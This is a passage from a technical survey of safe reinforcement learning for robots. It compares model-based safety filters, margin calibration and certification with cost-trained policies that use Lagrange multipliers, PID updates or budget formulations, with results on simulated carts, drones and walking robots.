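With enough slack, the state limits cannot make the problem unsolvable. If a push leaves the cart moving too fast to stop in time, a filter with a high penalty $\lambda$ on violations returns a plan that violates the limits as little as possible, which here means braking hard.

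The form of the price matters. In the earlier example of a subgoal 0.2 m inside a hazard's margin, a squared penalty $\lambda y^2$ left the path $0.2/(1+\lambda)$ metres inside, which is never quite zero. With a linear penalty $\lambda y$, the solver minimises $(0.2-y)^2 + \lambda y$ and gets

$$y = \max\left(0,\ 0.2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right),$$

which is exactly zero once $\lambda$ reaches 0.4. Kushwaha and Biron use linear slack for this reason. They prove that if the price is high enough, their filter violates a limit only when no permitted action satisfies all of them.

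Slack keeps the solver running, but the filter also needs a way to bring the machine back to safety, as *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) explains. Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a recovery method in 2021 in which a first optimisation computes how far the limits must be relaxed, and the filter then solves its usual problem with those relaxed limits. They designed the first optimisation so that the system converges back to the safe region. Kushwaha and Biron's filter is designed only to stop a violation from growing once the system has crossed a limit.

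### Margins use up control

Tightening a limit by a larger margin $\rho$ covers more model errors but requires more from the actuators. Kushwaha and Biron measure this with an authority ratio, which is the largest change the actuators can make to a constrained quantity in one step, divided by the margin.

The cart can change its speed by at most 1 m/s in one step. If the speed limit has a margin of 0.25 m/s, the ratio of this maximum change to the margin is 4, and most of the braking power remains available. With a margin of 0.8 m/s, the ratio is 1.25, and covering the possible prediction error can take up four fifths of the braking power. Kushwaha and Biron treat a ratio below 2 as a warning that the filter may often need slack.

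### A margin calibrated on the wrong data

Their study, which is entirely in simulation, shows how such a margin can fail when a policy learns. It uses a one-step barrier filter, not a trajectory optimiser. If $h$ is the distance to a limit, the filter requires

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_{\text{now}} + \rho.$$

On the drone tasks $\eta$ was 0.5. With a 5 cm margin, a drone 1 m above its altitude floor would therefore need a predicted height of at least 55 cm above the floor at the next step.

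The predictions come from a Koopman model, which appends nonlinear functions of the state to the state itself so that a linear equation, $z' \approx Az + Bu$, approximates the motion. Kushwaha and Biron first fitted this model to data from a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions. They then set the margin to cover 95 per cent of the prediction errors on held-out episodes of the same policy.

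On fresh episodes of that policy, the margin still covered 94 to 96 per cent of the errors. On other trained policies it covered far fewer. The median was 31 per cent when a 3D quadrotor tracked a path, and coverage in the worst quadrotor case was 3 per cent. Coverage fell as a policy's actions differed more from those of the policy that supplied the data.

The cause was that the data hardly varied the inputs independently of the state. Suppose a cart's true dynamics are $v' = v + u$, and the policy that collects the data always brakes with $u = -0.5v$. Every measurement then satisfies $v' = 0.5v$, and each of these models fits the data perfectly:

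$$v' = v + u, \qquad v' = 0.75v + 0.5u, \qquad v' = 0.5v.$$

At 2 m/s the data-collecting policy brakes at −1, and all three models correctly predict 1 m/s. If a new policy accelerates at +1 instead, they predict 3, 2 and 1 m/s respectively. The last model represents the braking as friction and gives the input no effect.

In the drone data, only about 3 per cent of the variation in the inputs was independent of the state. As a result, the fitted model's estimates of how strongly each of the four motors affects vertical speed were wrong by +37, +352, +92 and −238 per cent, and the last estimate had the wrong sign.

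Kushwaha and Biron then raised the noise from 0.02–0.05 to 0.3 in normalised units, so that the data contained many different inputs in similar states. Median coverage on the four quadrotor tasks rose to between 88 and 96 per cent. Two further rounds of data collection gave similar results. Coverage stayed poor for some policies, especially those that pushed the motors to their limits.

Enlarging the margins without correcting the model did not solve the problem. The margins had to grow by a factor of 5 to 13 to cover the errors of a policy that behaved very differently. The authority ratio for the altitude limits then fell to 0.71 on the 2D quadrotor and 1.9 on the 3D one, both below the warning level.

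Even with stronger excitation, median coverage also reached only 64 per cent on Walker and 53 per cent on HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots. Kushwaha and Biron suspect that their model cannot represent the feet striking the ground. For these robots they adjusted the margin throughout training, raising it after an error it did not cover and lowering it slightly otherwise. With a fixed margin instead, Walker broke the speed limit on 31.9 per cent of steps, up from 2.4 per cent, and HalfCheetah on 72.3 per cent, up from 0.

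Poor coverage is dangerous only when the machine operates near a limit. The trained SAC policies brought the quadrotors near a limit on at most 3 per cent of steps, so an occasional large prediction error rarely mattered. HalfCheetah ran close to its speed limit on 99 per cent of steps, and even with 95 per cent coverage it failed to meet the barrier condition on almost 5 per cent of steps.

### A heavier drone and a narrow corridor

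A good model of the original machine does not help much if the machine changes. When Kushwaha and Biron made the 3D quadrotor 5 per cent heavier, the SAC policies with the filter flew below the altitude floor in every episode. They then replaced the Koopman model with the simulator's own physical model of the unmodified drone. This model's one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, but the heavier drone still flew below the floor in every episode.

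The simulated motors can vary their thrust by only 10 per cent either side of what the normal drone needs to hover, so an extra 5 per cent of weight takes up half of the spare lift. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the failures to the added weight and this limit on thrust. However, in later tests with larger margins, which made the filter intervene earlier, at most 16 per cent of the heavier drone's episodes were unsafe.

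When the drone was 5 per cent lighter, the physical model reduced the share of unsafe episodes in the hovering task from 26 to 4 per cent.

Looking only one step ahead caused a different failure. In one navigation task, a robot runs along a corridor and can push only in the direction it is facing. To avoid a wall, it must turn before it pushes, and a one-step filter cannot plan that sequence. With a SAC policy, the filter used slack on 10.6 per cent of steps, and 26 per cent of episodes were unsafe. Larger margins only led to more slack. An authority ratio below 2 is only a rough warning, because the ratio was 0.91 in this task but 1.38 in another where the filter prevented every violation.

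A trajectory optimiser can plan a turn followed by a push, but this takes more computation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) does much of that computation in advance by training a neural network on trajectories that only just stay safe. The network learns to estimate which states leave room to recover. The paper's racing-car filter then uses the network to look ahead and computes its correction in about 3 milliseconds. The correction depends on how well the network has learned the edge of the safe region.

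### Certifying the finished controller

The usual statistical argument for a calibrated margin requires the calibration data and later operating data to come from the same distribution. Training violates this condition by changing the policy, so Kushwaha and Biron test the policy and filter together directly.

They freeze both and choose a list of margin sizes in advance, from eight times the calibrated margin down to none. Starting with the largest, they run 300 new episodes and count as unsafe any in which the machine breaks a limit the filter is meant to enforce. A margin passes if at most 8 episodes are unsafe. They test each smaller margin in turn on another 300 episodes, stop at the first failure, and keep the last margin that passed.

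The threshold follows from the binomial distribution. If the true risk were 5 per cent, we would expect about 15 unsafe episodes, and the chance of seeing 8 or fewer would be below 5 per cent. The procedure therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying a controller whose risk per episode exceeds 5 per cent. This holds however bad the model is, since the test uses only the observed outcomes. Each margin needs its own episodes because changing the margin changes where the machine goes.

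Of 80 trained policies, 68 received a certificate. None of those 68 exceeded the 5 per cent limit in 200 further episodes, and the worst was unsafe in 4 per cent of episodes. The 12 policies that did not receive a certificate were all PPO policies on drone tasks.

The 68 include 20 policies for balancing a pole on a cart that failed with the first list of margins, because its largest margin made the constraints impossible to satisfy together. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second list that started with a smaller margin, and all 20 passed on new episodes. For these policies, the chance of a wrong certificate over both attempts is at most 10 per cent.

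The SAC policies for the pole-balancing and drone tasks passed certification with no margin and lost no return. Certification greatly reduced the walking robots' returns. Without a margin, Walker broke its speed limit on few steps, but did so in 80 per cent of its episodes. A certified margin almost eliminated the violations but cut its average return from 2,546 to 318, mainly because the robot moved slowly.

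The certificate holds only while the policy and the margin stay fixed, so it does not cover training. Each policy update can change the risk by leading the machine into different states, so every update would require a new test. That would take far too many episodes, and on a real machine the tests could cause damage.

A certificate also applies only to the test conditions and the limits built into the filter. When Kushwaha and Biron randomly mixed normal episodes with delays, weight changes and other disturbances, they still certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies, mostly with larger margins on the 3D drone. They certified none of the ten pole-balancing policies, because a one-step delay alone made too many episodes unsafe.

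### Predictive filters that learn their model

A filter can also learn its model while the policy trains, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum filter did with a fixed set of polynomial terms. Neural networks can represent more complicated machines, but it is harder to know where to trust their predictions.

A trajectory optimiser can turn isolated model errors into dangerous plans. It searches for any plan that satisfies the constraints, so if the network wrongly predicts that a drone can stop instantly in some unfamiliar state, a plan through that state looks safe. This is why the filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues plans only where its networks largely agree. For a single state variable, its measure of certainty is

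$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} + \sigma^2_{\text{disagreement}}}.$$

The first variance is the networks' estimate of the machine's randomness, and the second measures how much their predictions differ. With a noise variance of 1, $G$ is 0.8 when the disagreement is 0.25 and 0.2 when it is 4. The filter averages $G$ over all state variables and rejects any plan whose average falls below a threshold.

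The theory requires an initial controller that keeps the machine safe while it collects the first data. Within the certain region, the model's average prediction must be correct, and the model must not underestimate the noise. The certain region must also never shrink, because the filter enlarges its terminal safe set with plans from earlier episodes, and those plans must remain valid. This last condition is hard to meet because retraining a neural network can make it less accurate in places where it used to be accurate.

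Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the predicted reachable sets on a simulated cart with a pole. All 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the sets. For this test, however, they assumed they knew the noise bound and how quickly the dynamics could change from one state to the next.

Frauenknecht and colleagues ran their learning experiments without the allowance for approximating the dynamics as linear, the margin on the certainty constraint, or the feedback that holds the machine close to its plan. They handled unsolvable problems with slack and a backup plan. The filter was safer than an earlier one that used the same kind of model without a certainty constraint. This advantage was larger on the cart-and-pole and the drone than on the simpler pendulum, where a planner has fewer unfamiliar states to exploit. The solver is still too slow for real-time use, which they name as one of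 the method's main limitations.

### Planning for every model that fits the data

Data-driven predictive control plans with a set of models instead of a single one. Selim and colleagues assume linear dynamics $x' = Ax + Bu + w$ with bounded noise, and compute a set containing every pair $(A,B)$ that could have produced the recorded data. A plan counts as safe only if it avoids the obstacles under every model in the set.

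For a cart with $v' = v + bu + w$, suppose an input of 1 raised the speed by 1.02 m/s and the noise $w$ is at most 0.1 m/s in either direction. Then $b$ lies between 0.92 and 1.12, and the filter has to allow for brakes as weak as 0.92 m/s². Further measurements can narrow this range.

The method needs varied data for the same reason the Koopman model does. Schoellig and colleagues state that data-driven predictive control requires data that meets a rank condition. Data from the cart that always brakes with $u = -0.5v$ would fail this condition, because the cart's input is proportional to its speed.

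Selim and colleagues also assume stationary obstacles and a known way to brake, and the plan must be long enough for the robot to stop. In simulation, a wheeled robot and a quadrotor trained with the layer had no collisions, while the same learning algorithm, TD3, had collision rates of 17 per cent for the wheeled robot and 22 per cent for the quadrotor without it. The wheeled robot reached its goal in 55 per cent of episodes with the layer and 38 per cent without it, and the quadrotor in 68 and 46 per cent. The one-step layer of Dalal and colleagues also prevented all collisions, but the robots reached their goals less often, in 53 and 61 per cent of episodes.

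These results do not fully test the theory. A wheeled robot's motion depends nonlinearly on its heading, so the guarantee applies only if the noise bound also covers the error from treating that motion as linear. Selim and colleagues leave nonlinear models and the amount of data needed for safety to future work.

### Learning the filter as well as the model

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trajectory optimiser with a second learned policy, which acts as the safety filter. In each cycle, the method, Dyna-SAuR, fits a group of neural networks to the available data, trains the filter inside this learned model, and then trains the task policy with the filter on, using both the model and the real environment. The new data improve the model for the next cycle.

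For each state, the filter policy outputs a vector $u$ with length between 0 and 1, which divides the possible actions into allowed and blocked ones. The direction of $u$ determines which side is allowed, and its length determines how much is blocked. For the cart, $u = -1/3$ allows every acceleration from −1 to 1/3, the same range that the predictive filter allows with four planned inputs. If the policy proposes a blocked action, the robot executes the closest allowed one.

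The filter policy receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the simulated robot remains both safe and in a region where the networks' uncertainty is low. Leaving that region incurs a penalty of 100, the same as a real failure, and ends the simulated run. A small penalty on the length of $u$ discourages the filter from blocking more than necessary.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on Walker and on a cart that must carry its pole to a goal near the end of the track. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three competing methods. On the cart, it had at most one failure per seed and the highest return of the safe methods. On Walker, its return was about the same as that of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. A model-based learner without a safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks.

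The failure counts exclude failures during the collection of the initial data, which came from existing controllers with random actions mixed in and no safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 such interactions and Walker 4 million. The comparison is fair in this respect, because the competing methods received the same amount of early experience and their failures during it were also excluded. But the result does not show that Walker can learn safely from scratch.

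The method also assumes that an action affects the motion linearly in any given state, and it gives no formal guarantee that the learned filter is safe. In a check on the cart, every one-step prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01. On Walker, which has 17 state variables, the certain region grew less and performance stopped improving. Training is also slow, taking about 8 hours per seed for the cart and 24 for Walker on a high-end graphics processor.

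### When the filter changes during training

Improving the model also changes the policy's environment, because the filter is part of that environment. In the earlier example with a tube, uncertainty limited the cart's first acceleration to 0.15 m/s². If better data removed the need for the tube, the limit would rise to 1/3 m/s². The same proposal of +1 in the same state would then lead to a different speed and position, although the cart had not changed.

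If the filter changed during training, a critic trained on the earlier results would have learned values for an environment that no longer exists. The proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* excludes this case by assuming a fixed filter. Off-policy algorithms are particularly vulnerable because they reuse old experience. A stored record of the policy's proposed action and its outcome becomes outdated when the filter changes, but a record of the executed action and its outcome remains valid.

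Dyna-SAuR uses this difference by keeping the executed actions from all cycles to train the dynamics model, but emptying the policy's memory at the start of each cycle. It also retrains the filter and the policy from scratch each cycle, and holds the filter fixed while the policy learns. This gives each policy a stable filter but repeats much of the training. On the cart, returns rose from cycle to cycle as the region where the model was certain spread towards the goal, which was far from the initial data.

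*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the related case of a policy that is given a new shield at deployment. Its algorithm uses a model of the environment and the shield to simulate further training before the robot acts, so that the value estimates account for the shield's corrections. This works if the surroundings stay the same. If other objects move, the algorithm cannot fully predict when the shield will intervene, so the simulated training may prepare the robot for the wrong corrections.

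## Model-based layers compared with constraints learned from cost signals

Most of the filters discussed so far use a model to predict what an action will do. A policy can also learn to respect constraints without a model, from a cost signal that marks each violation, so the engineer only has to recognise a violation when it happens.

### Learning from violations

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the right penalty size differs between tasks. Kushwaha and Biron tested this with SAC in their filter study. With a tenth of their standard penalty, 26 and 56 per cent of episodes on two cart-pole tasks were unsafe. With ten times the standard penalty, both tasks became safe at almost full return, but the return on a 3D drone path-tracking task fell from 192 to 75.

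A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it while the cost is over budget. Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, restricts each policy update instead. Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, describe it as a projection method. If $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of return and cost with respect to the policy's weights, each update $\Delta$ solves approximately

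$$\max_\Delta\ g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c + b^\top \Delta \le d, \quad D(\theta,\theta+\Delta) \le \delta.$$

$D$ measures how much the update changes the policy's action probabilities. Keeping it below $\delta$ confines the update to a trust region, where the linear estimates should be accurate. Suppose the policy averages 20 violating steps per episode, the limit is 25, and the update that most improves the return would add 8. CPO looks for an update that adds at most 5, which may be smaller or go in a different direction. It can therefore act before the policy exceeds the limit, and if the approximations hold, every policy during training nearly satisfies it.

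CPO requires on-policy training, so it cannot reuse old experience. Chow, Nachum and colleagues developed an alternative that also works with off-policy algorithms in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019). Their method starts from a policy that meets the cost budget and distributes the unused part of that budget over the states. If the current policy's expected cost is 15 and the budget is 25, the next policy may add up to 10 in total. One version corrects each action with a layer like that of Dalal and colleagues, but limits the estimated long-run cost instead of the next step's safety signal.

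Such estimates come from a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost or harm of an action. The critic in *FAITH* predicts the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes an action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $h$ is positive when the robot is in an unsafe state. For the cart approaching the wall, $h$ can be its position minus 10 m. After a first acceleration $a$ between 0 and 1 m/s², the hardest braking stops the cart at $9 + 3a$, so $Q_h = 3a - 1$. An action is safe if this value is at most zero, so accelerations up to 1/3 m/s² are safe. A perfect safety critic therefore gives the same boundary as the predictive filter with four planned inputs, but it has to learn that boundary from experience that includes collisions or near-collisions.

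Errors in a safety critic are more harmful if the algorithm also uses the critic to set the multiplier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the robot from learning a safe policy. The remedy was to adjust the multiplier using the actual cost of each training episode.

### Why a multiplier can oscillate

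The multiplier rises only after violations have happened, and the policy then takes time to adjust. Suppose a policy averages 25 violating steps per episode, exactly its budget, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0. At each update, pursuing reward adds 10 violating steps and each unit of $\lambda$ removes 10, so a multiplier of 1 would keep the number of violating steps constant. The usual rule, with a step size of 0.1, raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 for each violating step above the budget and lowers it by 0.1 for each step below.

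| Policy update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule: cost | 25 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Usual rule: multiplier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With proportional term: cost | 25 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| With proportional term: multiplier | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the usual rule, the cost first rises to 35 because nothing discourages violations. The rise stops when the multiplier reaches 1, but the cost is still over budget, so the multiplier increases to 2. The policy then becomes overly cautious, and its cost falls. The multiplier is still 2 when the cost returns to 25, so the cost keeps falling to 15. The multiplier then falls past 1 to 0, violations return, and the cycle repeats every six updates.

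The usual rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed oscillations in Safety Gym, with the multiplier lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. In most of the environments they tried, the cost either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly.

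Changing the multiplier's step size does not fully solve the problem. In one set of experiments, increasing it made the oscillations smaller and shorter, but with further increases the multiplier jumped between extremes and the return fell. A small step size delays the response to violations. Convergence proofs for these methods usually require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training may produce many unsafe policies before it reaches a safe one.

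### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues replace the usual rule with PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,(J_c-d) + K_I\,I + K_D\max(0,\ J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\big).$$

$I$ is the accumulated excess cost, kept at or above zero. The proportional term responds to the current excess and falls to zero once the cost is within budget. In the table, $K_P$ and $K_I$ are both 0.1 and $K_D$ is 0. When the cost reaches 35, the proportional and integral terms each contribute 1. The resulting multiplier of 2 brings the cost back to the budget of 25, where the proportional term is zero and the remaining multiplier of 1 holds the cost steady. Real training settles less neatly because cost measurements are noisy and the policy's response keeps changing.

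The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost exceeds its limit. If the limit is 25, the cost rises from 10 to 20 and all three gains are 0.1, the proportional term is −0.5, the integral term is 0 and the derivative term is 1. The multiplier is therefore already 0.5 while the cost is still 5 below the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks, averaging four runs per setting. It reduced violations on all four tasks for a wide range of integral gains. On a hard task with a twelve-jointed robot, it also reached combinations of high return and low cost that the usual rule could not. These results are good evidence that training is smoother within a run, but not that results differ less between seeds.

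PID control adds settings that an engineer has to tune. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), large proportional and derivative gains can themselves cause oscillation, while small ones make the multiplier respond slowly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that well-tuned gains rarely transfer to other tasks.

Their own method continuously estimates how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as changes in the policy, and compensates for it. Its cost budget starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly to the real limit. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations with competitive rewards. Because the loose early budget deliberately permits violations, the method suits training in a simulator better than on a machine that must not fail.

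Giving every state its own multiplier can make oscillation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to the network that predicts the multipliers, because that network can over-penalise safe states near hazards. The paper's remedy includes an extra penalty that responds immediately to violations.

### Replacing the multiplier with a budget

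Another group of methods avoids the search for a multiplier. That search is for a saddle point, where the policy maximises an objective that the multiplier minimises. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the multiplier with a budget $z$ for the task's own cost $J$, such as travel time:

$$\min_z\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\} \le 0.$$

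Here $h(\pi)$ is the worst constraint violation under policy $\pi$. For a fixed budget $z$, the inner problem looks for the policy that minimises the larger of the violation and the amount by which the cost exceeds $z$. If a policy can bring both to zero or below, the budget is achievable. The outer problem looks for the smallest achievable budget.

Suppose a cart has to travel 12 m at a constant speed $v$ of at most 3 m/s. With a time budget of $b$ seconds, the cart exceeds the budget by $12/v-b$ and the speed limit by $v-3$. With a budget of 3 seconds, the larger of these two terms is at least 0.46, so no speed satisfies both conditions. With 5 seconds, the larger term can be as low as −0.39, so a smaller budget may be possible. With 4 seconds, both terms are zero at 3 m/s, which is the best safe speed.

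This reformulation helps most when the limit is zero violations. The multiplier then never falls, and the policy updates grow with it. Stooke and colleagues limit the updates by dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$, but as So and Fan point out, this makes the reward's influence vanish. With $\lambda = 99$, the reward has only 1 per cent of the weight. Changing $z$, in contrast, shifts one of the two terms without changing its slope.

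So and Fan use PPO to train one policy for many budgets by giving it the budget $z$ as an extra input. A second network then learns the smallest achievable budget for each state. In simulations that included a fighter jet with 17 state variables, their controllers were at least as safe as those from existing methods and could settle at the goal from a region of starting states about ten times larger. Settling at the goal is stability in the control-theory sense, which is different from training stability.

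*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) provides more direct evidence about learning. Without the budget formulation, its method produced value estimates that were badly out of scale, and the actions became erratic. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) applies the same approach to automated vehicles. But these policies still learn about danger by encountering it, so the gain in stability does not make early training safe.

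### A head-to-head comparison

Kushwaha and Biron compared a model-based filter with both kinds of cost-trained policy on two simulated walking robots and six tasks from Safe-Control-Gym, a set of simulated carts and drones. Their filter looks only one step ahead, so the results do not directly measure how a trajectory optimiser would perform. All three methods used SAC, with five seeds per task and 50 test episodes per seed. The multiplier had a budget of 1 per cent of steps.

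| Task | Return: filter | Return: multiplier | Return: penalty | Steps breaking any limit: filter | Multiplier | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 136 | 136 | 118 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Cart and pole, tracking | 136 | 137 | 136 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, hovering | 218 | 218 | 215 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 214 | 217 | 209 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
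| 3D quadrotor, hovering | 223 | 218 | 214 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 213 | 204 | 192 | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Walker | 2,540 | 2,835 | 2,697 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,710 | 2,681 | 2,751 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the cart and drone tasks, the filtered policies never broke a limit that the filter encoded. In 3D tracking, however, the filter encoded only a minimum altitude, and the filtered policy broke other limits, such as those on speed and tilt, on 12.6 per cent of steps. The cost-trained policies broke none, because their cost signal covered every limit.

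The filtered policy's higher return in 3D tracking is therefore weak evidence for filtering. Plain SAC earned 212, broke some limit on 12.2 per cent of steps and flew too low in only 2 per cent of episodes, so the filter had almost nothing to correct. When Kushwaha and Biron added a multiplier for all the limits to the filtered policy, the violations disappeared and the return fell to 204, the same as with the multiplier alone, so the extra 9 points came from breaking limits that the other policies stayed within.

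The cart-and-pole results favour the filter more. It prevented all violations at about the same return, whereas the multiplier policies broke an encoded limit in 3.6 per cent of balancing episodes and 9.6 per cent of tracking episodes. The 9.6 per cent is an average over seeds with a standard deviation of 13.8 points, so some runs were much less safe than others despite similar returns. The penalty method's balancing return also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41. On the drones, returns varied by at most 3 points between seeds for all three methods.

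The filter achieved its results with the correction penalty, which stopped its runs from stalling, so both approaches needed a fix or tuning before they trained reliably.

Filtering also reduced violations during training when the filter covered all the limits. In 2D tracking, training produced 5.7 violations per 1,000 steps with the filter, 13.8 with the penalty and 24.5 with the multiplier. In 3D tracking, the filtered policy violated limits about as often as plain SAC, because most violations involved limits that the filter did not encode. On Walker, the penalty method had the fewest training violations.

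Cost-trained policies can have another advantage, because their critics estimate costs many steps ahead. In the corridor where a robot must turn before it can push away from a wall, 26 per cent of episodes were unsafe with the one-step filter and 16 per cent with the multiplier, at similar returns. With the penalty method, only 6 per cent were unsafe, but the return was 116, compared with 838 with the filter.

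Neither approach was consistently more robust to changes in the drone or the forces on it. When the drone was 5 per cent lighter, the filtered policy was unsafe in 26 per cent of 3D hovering episodes, while the policies trained on cost signals were unsafe in none. Under a constant downward force in 3D tracking, the filtered policy and the policy trained with a multiplier never violated the altitude limit, but the policy trained with a penalty violated it in 16 per cent of episodes.

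### Adding a filter to a cost-trained policy

Kushwaha and Biron then tested 120 policies trained without a filter. Of these, 78 passed their certification test as trained, and 114 passed with a filter added. Most of the gain came from plain SAC, where the number passing rose from 12 to 35 of 40. Of the 80 cost-trained policies, 66 passed without the filter and 79 passed with it.

The filter had an advantage in this test because a filtered policy could pass with any of several safety margins, whereas an unfiltered policy had only one attempt. The filter barely reduced return on the carts and drones. On the walking robots, it cut the average return of certified SAC policies from 7,267 to 543 because it enforced the speed limit by slowing the robots down.

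### Filters with learned constraints

Some recent designs keep a separate filter but learn it from experience, so they need no model of the machine. *FAITH* trains one network to propose actions and another to correct them using the safety critic. The correcting network learns to minimise

$$\|\bar a-a\|^2 + \kappa \max\big(0,\ Q_h(s,\bar a)+\delta\big),$$

where $a$ is the proposed action, $\bar a$ the executed one, $\delta$ a margin and $\kappa$ the weight on safety. If the cart's policy proposes 1 m/s² and there is no margin, a weight of 0.2 gives an acceleration of 0.7 m/s², which is unsafe. Any weight of at least 4/9 gives the correct limit of 1/3 m/s².

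In a simulated task with a cart-like system, reducing the filter's safety weight to a quarter of its standard value lowered the share of safe episodes from 100 to 0.01 per cent. The filter therefore also has a weight to tune, but this weight does not enter the objective of the task policy, which only maximises reward. In the same task, a method based on multipliers gave widely varying results over three seeds, which *FAITH* attributes to the method's unstable saddle-point search.

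*FAITH* was also tested on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering a space reserved for people. The robot stayed out in 99.95 per cent of episodes with the filter and 80.4 per cent without it. The filtered robot kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return.

A simple model-based filter performed nearly as well as *FAITH*. It treated the robot as a point that could change its walking speed instantly, and it adjusted only the speed command, leaving balance to a trained walking policy. With one setting, it kept 99.71 per cent of episodes safe with almost the same return. A robot with many joints may therefore not need a detailed model if a simple one captures the motion that matters for safety.

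When the humanoid was pushed, *FAITH* kept 85.5 per cent of episodes safe, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best version of the simple filter. In episodes where every method failed, *FAITH*'s robot intruded least into the protected space because it had learned to fall away from it. *FAITH*'s average return was lower, at 80 against 116. The humanoid tests included no cost-trained policies because those methods had performed poorly on the robot. The tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics.

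*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the predictive filter's quadratic program but learns its constraints. In a conventional filter, the cart's dynamics give the condition $9 + 3a \le 10$. The paper's method uses PPO to learn the coefficients of such conditions, with a reward for avoiding violations and changing the proposed action as little as possible. The solver runs for a fixed number of iterations, typically ten, so its computing time is predictable. On a cart with a pole, each step took about 60,000 arithmetic operations, compared with 2.2 million for the conventional filter.

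The learned filter violated no constraints in the tests, even when large disturbances to the proposed actions left the conventional filter without a solution. The conventional filter was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it used a linear approximation of the dynamics. Slack variables would also have let its solver return an action, though not necessarily a safe one.

Yin and colleagues derive a mathematical test that can certify the trained filter for every proposed action. The test requires known linear dynamics and a solver that runs until it converges, so certifying the filter requires a model of the system even though training it does not. They tested the filter on three small simulated systems with conventional controllers, so it remains unknown how well a reinforcement-learning policy would train on top of it.

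### Choosing between the approaches

| | Model-based layer | Learned filter | Cost-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge | A model, its error bounds and a formula for each limit | A measure of harm and unsafe or near-unsafe experience | A signal that reports violations |
| Safety during training | Good for encoded limits while the model holds | Poor until the filter has learned | Poor until the policy has learned |
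| Limits that are hard to write down | Not covered | Covered if harm is measurable | Covered on average |
| Computation per action | Under a millisecond for simple one-step filters, but often much more for trajectory optimisers | A few network evaluations or a short fixed calculation | One network evaluation |
| Many joints and contact | Difficult unless a simple model is enough | Promising results in simulation | Good on two walking robots, poor on the humanoid |
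| Tuning | Margins, planning horizon and choice of limits | Safety weight and critic training | Penalty weight or multiplier gains |

A model-based layer is easier to justify than learned constraints when violations early in training could cause damage and the engineer can write down the limits. Better multiplier updates can reduce early violations by a policy trained on cost signals, but they do not prevent them. Yang and colleagues' subgoal method also outperformed five cost-based methods when the violation limit was zero, though the subgoals themselves may explain part of the improvement.

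Training in a simulator favours learning constraints from cost signals, because early violations do no harm. This approach needs no separate model, and the finished policy responds quickly. Model-based layers can also slow training. Even the fast one-step filter of Kushwaha and Biron made training take 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as plain SAC, and the predictive filter for the small quadrotor made each training step about five times slower.

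The case for learning from cost is also stronger when violations are easy to detect but hard to predict. Encoding more limits does not always solve the problem. When Kushwaha and Biron added limits on two rotation angles to the 3D tracking filter, the share of steps with violations fell only from 12.6 to 8.1 per cent, and the return fell from 213 to 200. When they added limits on one of those angles and on forward speed, the drone broke an encoded limit in 21 per cent of episodes.

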